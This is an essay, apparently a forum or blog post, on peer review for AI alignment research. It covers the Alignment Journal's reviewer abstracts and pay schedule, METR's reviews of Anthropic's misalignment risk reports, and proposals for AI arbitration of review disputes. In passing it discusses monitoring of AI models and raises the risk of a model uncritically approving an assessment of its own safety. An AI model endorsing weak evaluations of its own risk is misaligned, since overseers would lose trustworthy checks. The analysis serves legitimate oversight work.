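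The founders described their plans for reviewers earlier in the year and called them tentative. They have since settled some open questions, such as the acceptance criteria and the grounds for desk rejection. The September announcement still refers to reviewer abstracts, and researchers can still volunteer to review papers listed on the journal's homepage. The announcement doesn't mention pay or rules on AI use, so those plans may have changed or may still change.

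To be accepted, a paper must be correct, add to the understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. The journal welcomes conceptual arguments if they are "precise enough to be wrong". That requirement also helps hold reviewers to account, because a reviewer who rejects a precise argument can say which step fails, and the authors can dispute it. Reviewers are much harder to hold to account when they judge a paper's value, because the claim that nobody needs to read it now is hard to refute.

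### A public abstract by a reviewer

Each paper accepted by the Alignment Journal will appear with two abstracts, one by the authors and one by a reviewer. The reviewer's abstract summarises the paper, gives its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and suggests who would benefit from reading it. The journal argues that experts put a lot of time into a review, and that most of this time is wasted if readers learn only that the paper was accepted. Authors needn't endorse the reviewer's abstract. If they object to it and cannot agree on a change with the reviewer and editor, they can still withdraw the paper.

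The founders tried this at ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series. They asked for 150 to 500 words and told reviewers to describe a deficiency explicitly instead of calling something weak, in effect asking for anchored criticism. They had worried that authors and reviewers would fight over the wording, but there was very little conflict.

An anonymous reviewer wrote the abstract for Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on random neural networks and described its theorem as a fairly straightforward but useful extension of known results. Daniel Herrmann signed the abstract for Abram Demski's paper on when an agent would have reason to change how it makes decisions. He warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions, including that copies of an agent can recognise one another and coordinate. In another signed abstract, Rif Saurous wrote that Aryeh Brill's model of general intelligence leaves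 a central result unexplained, namely why many general-purpose circuits suddenly appear once a network is large enough.

The two signed abstracts contain more specific criticism than the anonymous one, which is mild evidence against the common objection that naming reviewers makes them softer. But the journal picked the three abstracts as illustrations, ODYSSEY had accepted all three papers, and both named reviewers had chosen to sign. A reviewer with something harsher to say about a powerful colleague's paper might have declined to sign.

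A signed abstract puts the reviewer's reputation at stake. Readers can see that Herrmann treated the assumption about copies in Demski's theorems as a real limitation, and they can judge him by that if somebody later proves the theorems without it or if it turns out to be fatal.

### When authors learn who reviewed them

The journal plans to hide reviewers' names from authors during review and publish those names by default if it accepts the paper. Editors can grant permanent anonymity in unusual circumstances. If the journal rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous, but the authors may publish the discussion.

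This makes reviewers more answerable to the public for accepting a bad paper than for rejecting a good one. The founders concede that a reviewer could still unjustly "torpedo" a good paper without anyone outside the journal learning who did it. Publishing the discussion would let readers judge the criticism, and the editor, who knows the reviewer's name, can stop inviting that reviewer. But authors may be reluctant to publicize a rejection, even an unfair one.

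The policy also gives reviewers who want to stay anonymous a reason to recommend rejection, since doing so can improve their chances. A reviewer who opposed a paper and was overruled will be named to its authors, who may later assess the reviewer's grant or job application. Editors could reasonably count that as an unusual circumstance, at least for junior reviewers. Anonymity during review isn't secure either, since the founders accept they cannot stop authors from using an LLM to guess who wrote a report.

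Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. According to the September announcement, one of the senior editors leads a team at Google DeepMind, and one of the journal's advisers works on OpenAI's safety team. Advisers do not normally handle papers, and an adviser who agrees to act as ombudsman can hear complaints against editors. Editors will usually invite at most one reviewer whom the authors suggest. Letting people nominate themselves as reviewers could attract those with a real interest in a paper, but also the author's friends or competitors. Publishing reviewers' names helps because an outsider may recognise a former co-author whom the editor missed, but this safeguard works only after a paper has been accepted.

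### Using AI and answering for the result

The Alignment Journal proposes to let editors, reviewers and authors use any AI tools they like. Reviewers would tick a box to disclose AI use, and everyone in the discussion could see the disclosure. Reviewers would also be responsible for each claim as a product of their own judgement. Passing on an LLM's error would be as serious as repeating a false claim heard offhand from a colleague.

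Editors will probably learn little from the tick box. Alignment researchers use AI heavily, so most honest reviewers will tick it, and the EA Forum's experience suggests that some people will disclose too little and others too much. Making reviewers responsible for every claim matters more, provided that editors enforce it. If a reviewer says a proof assumes its conclusion but cannot point to the step, the editor can discount the objection, ask the reviewer to redo the review, or choose another reviewer next time. The editor doesn't need to find out whether an LLM suggested the objection.

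The journal also wants AI to screen submissions before they reach reviewers. Its system would look for mistakes that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two of the paper, such as a mathematical error, an unreliable inference or a failure to address a standard counterargument. At first, only the editor would see the results. If they prove accurate, the system might later send papers back to the authors automatically, with an explanation. The authors could resubmit after affirming that they had considered the criticism and fixed any valid problems.

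Automatic returns would shift work onto authors, who might spend a day answering a mistaken objection that no person had checked. The founders accept that returning papers automatically is justified only if the flagged problems are consistently real and significant. They also plan to let authors bypass the check, though nervous authors may comply anyway. Riedel, one of the two managing editors, expects that editors can reject low-quality submissions by hand for now, but it is unclear how soon they will need automated help.

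Reviewers would see a specialised AI report only after submitting their own, so that their first opinions are independent of it. This may waste some time if the AI has found a problem a reviewer would have wanted to pursue from the start, but the editor can see what each reviewer found unaided.

### What the proposed pay would reward

The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible schedule starts with $100 plus $20 for each page, not counting appendices. An "excellent" review doubles that amount. The reviewer also earns $100 for each week before the four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the abstract. For a paper of *p* pages,

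pay = *k* × (100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + 300*a*,

where *k* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, *w* is the number of weeks early, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer writes the abstract and 0 if not. The first two rows of the table are the journal's own examples, and the other two apply the same schedule to different cases.

| Review of a 20-page paper | Base | Quality | Speed | Abstract | Total |
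|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one week early | $500 | – | $100 | – | $600 |
| Excellent, two weeks early, with the abstract | $500 | $500 | $200 | $300 | $1,500 |
| Standard, on the first day | $500 | – | $400 | – | $900 |
| Excellent, at the deadline | $500 | $500 | – | – | $1,000 |

A reviewer who pastes in an LLM's report on the first day could thus earn $900 if the editor considers it standard, only $100 less than someone who takes four weeks to submit an excellent one. If the careful reviewer works for 15 hours and the other for half an hour, the careful reviewer earns about $67 an hour and the other earns $1,800. A flat payment would also tempt reviewers to automate, but the speed bonus makes the temptation stronger.

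An editor who refuses to pay for poor reports may still end up paying for AI-written ones, because King and Worthington found that AI reviews were better than those of well-paid experts. A pasted AI review might even earn the bonus for excellence. The journal could buy a report from Refine, a specialised AI reviewing service, for $30 to $50. Paying a person many times as much makes sense only if that person adds something, such as knowledge of the field or a willingness to defend the criticism when the authors reply.

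The ODYSSEY trial suggests that the payment schedule may reward the wrong stage of review. ODYSSEY offered $200 for a useful review, another $200 if it was excellent, and $100 for the abstract. Each paper cost about $850, for an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus the abstract. If every review was at least useful, the $300 average means that about half were excellent, so either the reviewers were very good or the standard was generous. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but responded more slowly after the conference. They have to defend their criticisms in those later responses, but the proposed speed bonus depends only on when the first report arrives. Holding back part of the fee until the discussion ends would give reviewers a reason to keep responding.

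The trial could not show whether pay improved the reviews. It had no unpaid group for comparison, and the conference deadline may explain why the first reports were prompt. When the founders described the trial, they had not yet sent the payments or asked reviewers about them. The trial did show that reviewers would write readable abstracts under these terms, though they might have done so without pay.

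Pay could also weaken the motives that make people review for free. The founders note that parents in Israel collected their children late more often after day-care centres began fining late pickups. Reviewers might dispute an editor's rating, suspect that favourable reviews earn more, or see money go to the editor's friends. The abstract bonus gives a reviewer a small financial reason to favour acceptance, because a rejected paper has no abstract. Some government researchers and foreign students cannot accept payment. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, but admits that this is a much weaker incentive.

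The founders think an average of about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical US research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce. That seems right for a small journal with philanthropic funding. Paying the same rate for every ICML 2026 submission would have cost about $74 million.

### Publishing the review whatever it says

The Unjournal arranges and funds public evaluations of research that is already available, mainly in economics, policy and other social sciences. It is not a journal, so it makes no acceptance decisions. It publishes the evaluations and ratings with a manager's summary and the authors' response, so an unfair evaluation appears next to the authors' objections. At the Alignment Journal, readers would see an unfair negative review only if the authors chose to publish it.

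The Unjournal's working policy on AI, which partly inspired the Alignment Journal's, also separates checking from judging. It encourages evaluators to use AI for extensive checks they could not do by hand and discourages them from using it for overall evaluations or ratings. They must disclose their AI use, ideally with a link to the output. A link is more useful than a tick box because readers can see what the evaluator added or left out.

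The approach has barely been tried on technical alignment work. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a discussion page from April, lists earlier evaluations of work such as a survey of experts on AI safety practices and a forecasting tournament on existential risk. But the organisation acknowledges there that it had no clear strategy for the area after more than a year, and asks how to avoid duplicating the Alignment Journal.

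The same page shows how slow such evaluation can be. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord argued on the EA Forum that reinforcement learning, a popular way of training AI models, was extremely inefficient compared with the earlier stage of training. His estimate depended on reading slopes off charts whose axes the companies had partly hidden. Six months later, The Unjournal knew of no independent audit of his calculations and was still deciding whether to commission one. By then, several newer results had changed the debate. A quick anchored comment on one of Ord's slopes in the first week might have helped readers more than a thorough evaluation half a year later.

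### Named reviewers with private evidence

Even a named, competent reviewer who is willing to answer questions may be unable to give readers a way to check the conclusion. This happened when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic, which makes Claude, had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. It published a redacted version of the report in August and gave METR the internal version.

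Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

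An outside commenter could read the public report carefully and still wrongly conclude that the monitoring was fairly strong. They also cannot tell whether METR interpreted the missing examples correctly. METR identifies a specific weakness, but readers cannot inspect some of the evidence for it, so they have to rely on the reviewers' judgement and honesty.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter their conclusions. They had seen only the internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), in a Japanese news report, describes broader terms that Anthropic announced on October 15. Six METR staff would get nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic would have no veto over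 publication of their risk analysis.

More access has not made the conclusions easier for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But it acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second opinion would be especially useful, and outsiders cannot give one without seeing that evidence.

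There are still reasons to give METR's conclusions some weight. Not all of them favoured Anthropic. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it published both its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so readers could see how its opinion had changed.

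Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest. METR also depends on Anthropic's permission for its access. The comparison with accounting is fair, but the article appeared before the October terms took effect, and social ties do not show that any particular finding was wrong. Rejecting everyone with such ties might leave few people able to do the work.

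In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises a more basic problem. Auditors usually compare a company's accounts with agreed standards, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop such standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. Even a perfectly independent METR would not solve this, because other researchers learn little about how to assess risk if they see only a verdict and not the evidence for it.

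If evidence is too sensitive to publish, a second evaluator with the same access could review it separately, and the company could agree to release it after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors. METR would have more to lose from a careless conclusion if it knew others would eventually see the evidence it had relied on.

### Arguing before an AI

The Alignment Journal is also watching a proposal by Allen-Zhu and Xu (2025) called DOGE. Normally, a reviewer and an author try to convince each other, often over several rounds, and an editor steps in if they cannot agree. Under DOGE, both would instead try to convince an AI arbitrator. The arbitrator could ask the reviewer which step of a proof fails, put the answer to the author, and press either for details within minutes.

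Allen-Zhu and Xu consider arbitration easier than reviewing because each side would find the other's mistakes. They supported this with experiments on one real rejection from ICLR 2025 and concluded that leading models could already arbitrate reliably. One case is little evidence of that, but models have improved a great deal since.

The Alignment Journal notes a resemblance to a result in complexity theory, IP = PSPACE. Roughly, a checker with little computing power can verify answers to a far wider range of problems by questioning an all-powerful but untrusted prover than researchers believe it could by reading a short written proof. The analogy helps explain why questioning makes checking easier, but it doesn't show that an LLM would arbitrate well, since the theorem concerns exact mathematical questions and a checker that follows its procedure perfectly.

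The journal thinks arbitration is much more promising for factual disputes than for questions of importance, which often depend on taste that experts struggle to put into words. If a reviewer claims that a definition excludes an obvious case, an arbitrator can ask for the case and check whether the definition excludes it. The arbitrator has much less to check if the reviewer thinks the definition is uninteresting.

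An arbitrator's mistakes also raise the question of who would answer for them. Unlike a reviewer, the model has no career or reputation at stake, and the company that made it is unlikely to defend a ruling on a lemma. If the editor simply follows the ruling, nobody is accountable for it. It would be better for the arbitrator to quote the claim that decided the dispute, and for a named editor to adopt or reject the ruling and give reasons. The authors could then appeal to the senior editors, as with any other decision. A journal with few disputes could check every ruling this way, but a large conference might be able to check only a sample.

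The editor would also need to check that the panel is as varied as it looks. If the author and reviewer both get their arguments from Claude, and Claude also arbitrates, all three could overlook the same gap. A model should certainly not make the final judgment on claims about its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment risk assessment. The review may contain useful criticisms, but Claude would lose nothing by approving a bad assessment.

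### What could work for forum comments

A forum cannot copy most of this, because it has no editor to assign a critic to each post and few people would spend 15 hours on a comment for the reputation alone. But some parts need little organisation. For example, a popular post's author could invite one of its critics to summarise the discussion in the style of a reviewer abstract, stating which objections survived and which readers they matter to. Later readers would then not have to read a hundred comments, and signing the summary with a real name or long-standing pseudonym would give the critic a reason to be fair.

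Forums can also make people responsible for every claim they post, whatever tools they used. LessWrong's 2025 policy already asked users to vouch for LLM-assisted text, but vouching means little if nothing happens when a claim turns out to be false. Moderators might limit how often someone can post after that person has made several confident objections and could not defend them when asked. The rule would apply equally to people who write without AI, so moderators would not need a detector. They already lack the time to enforce it for everyone, so they could review only users who receive many complaints.

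Payment would work better for confirmed errors than for comments. Suppose a funder offers $200 to the first person who finds a serious mistake in a post. Someone who generates LLM comments with a 2% chance of being right would earn $4 per comment on average, which is far more than the text costs to produce, and the author would have to check about 50 comments for each real mistake. A deposit of *d* dollars, lost if the objection is wrong, changes the expected gain to

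0.02 × 200 − 0.98 × *d*.

This falls below zero when *d* is above about $4. A person with an even chance of being right would still expect to gain about $97 after risking a $5 deposit. These numbers are illustrative. If LLM comments were right as often as a good AI reviewer's criticisms, the deposit wouldn't deter people from posting them, but then the author would have little reason to want to prevent them.

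Even a small deposit could deter a newcomer who is unsure of an objection. Someone also has to decide whether the objection was right, and authors shouldn't do this because they would be judging their own mistakes. An AI arbitrator could give a first opinion, and a moderator or another researcher could take responsibility for the decision.

An easier option is to record which comments lead to corrections. When an author corrects a post, the forum could ask which comment prompted the correction and display that comment on the commenter's profile. This would reward a pseudonymous newcomer as readily as a professor. Authors might credit their friends or quietly fix an error without crediting anyone, but other users could see both versions of the post and point out the comment the author left out.
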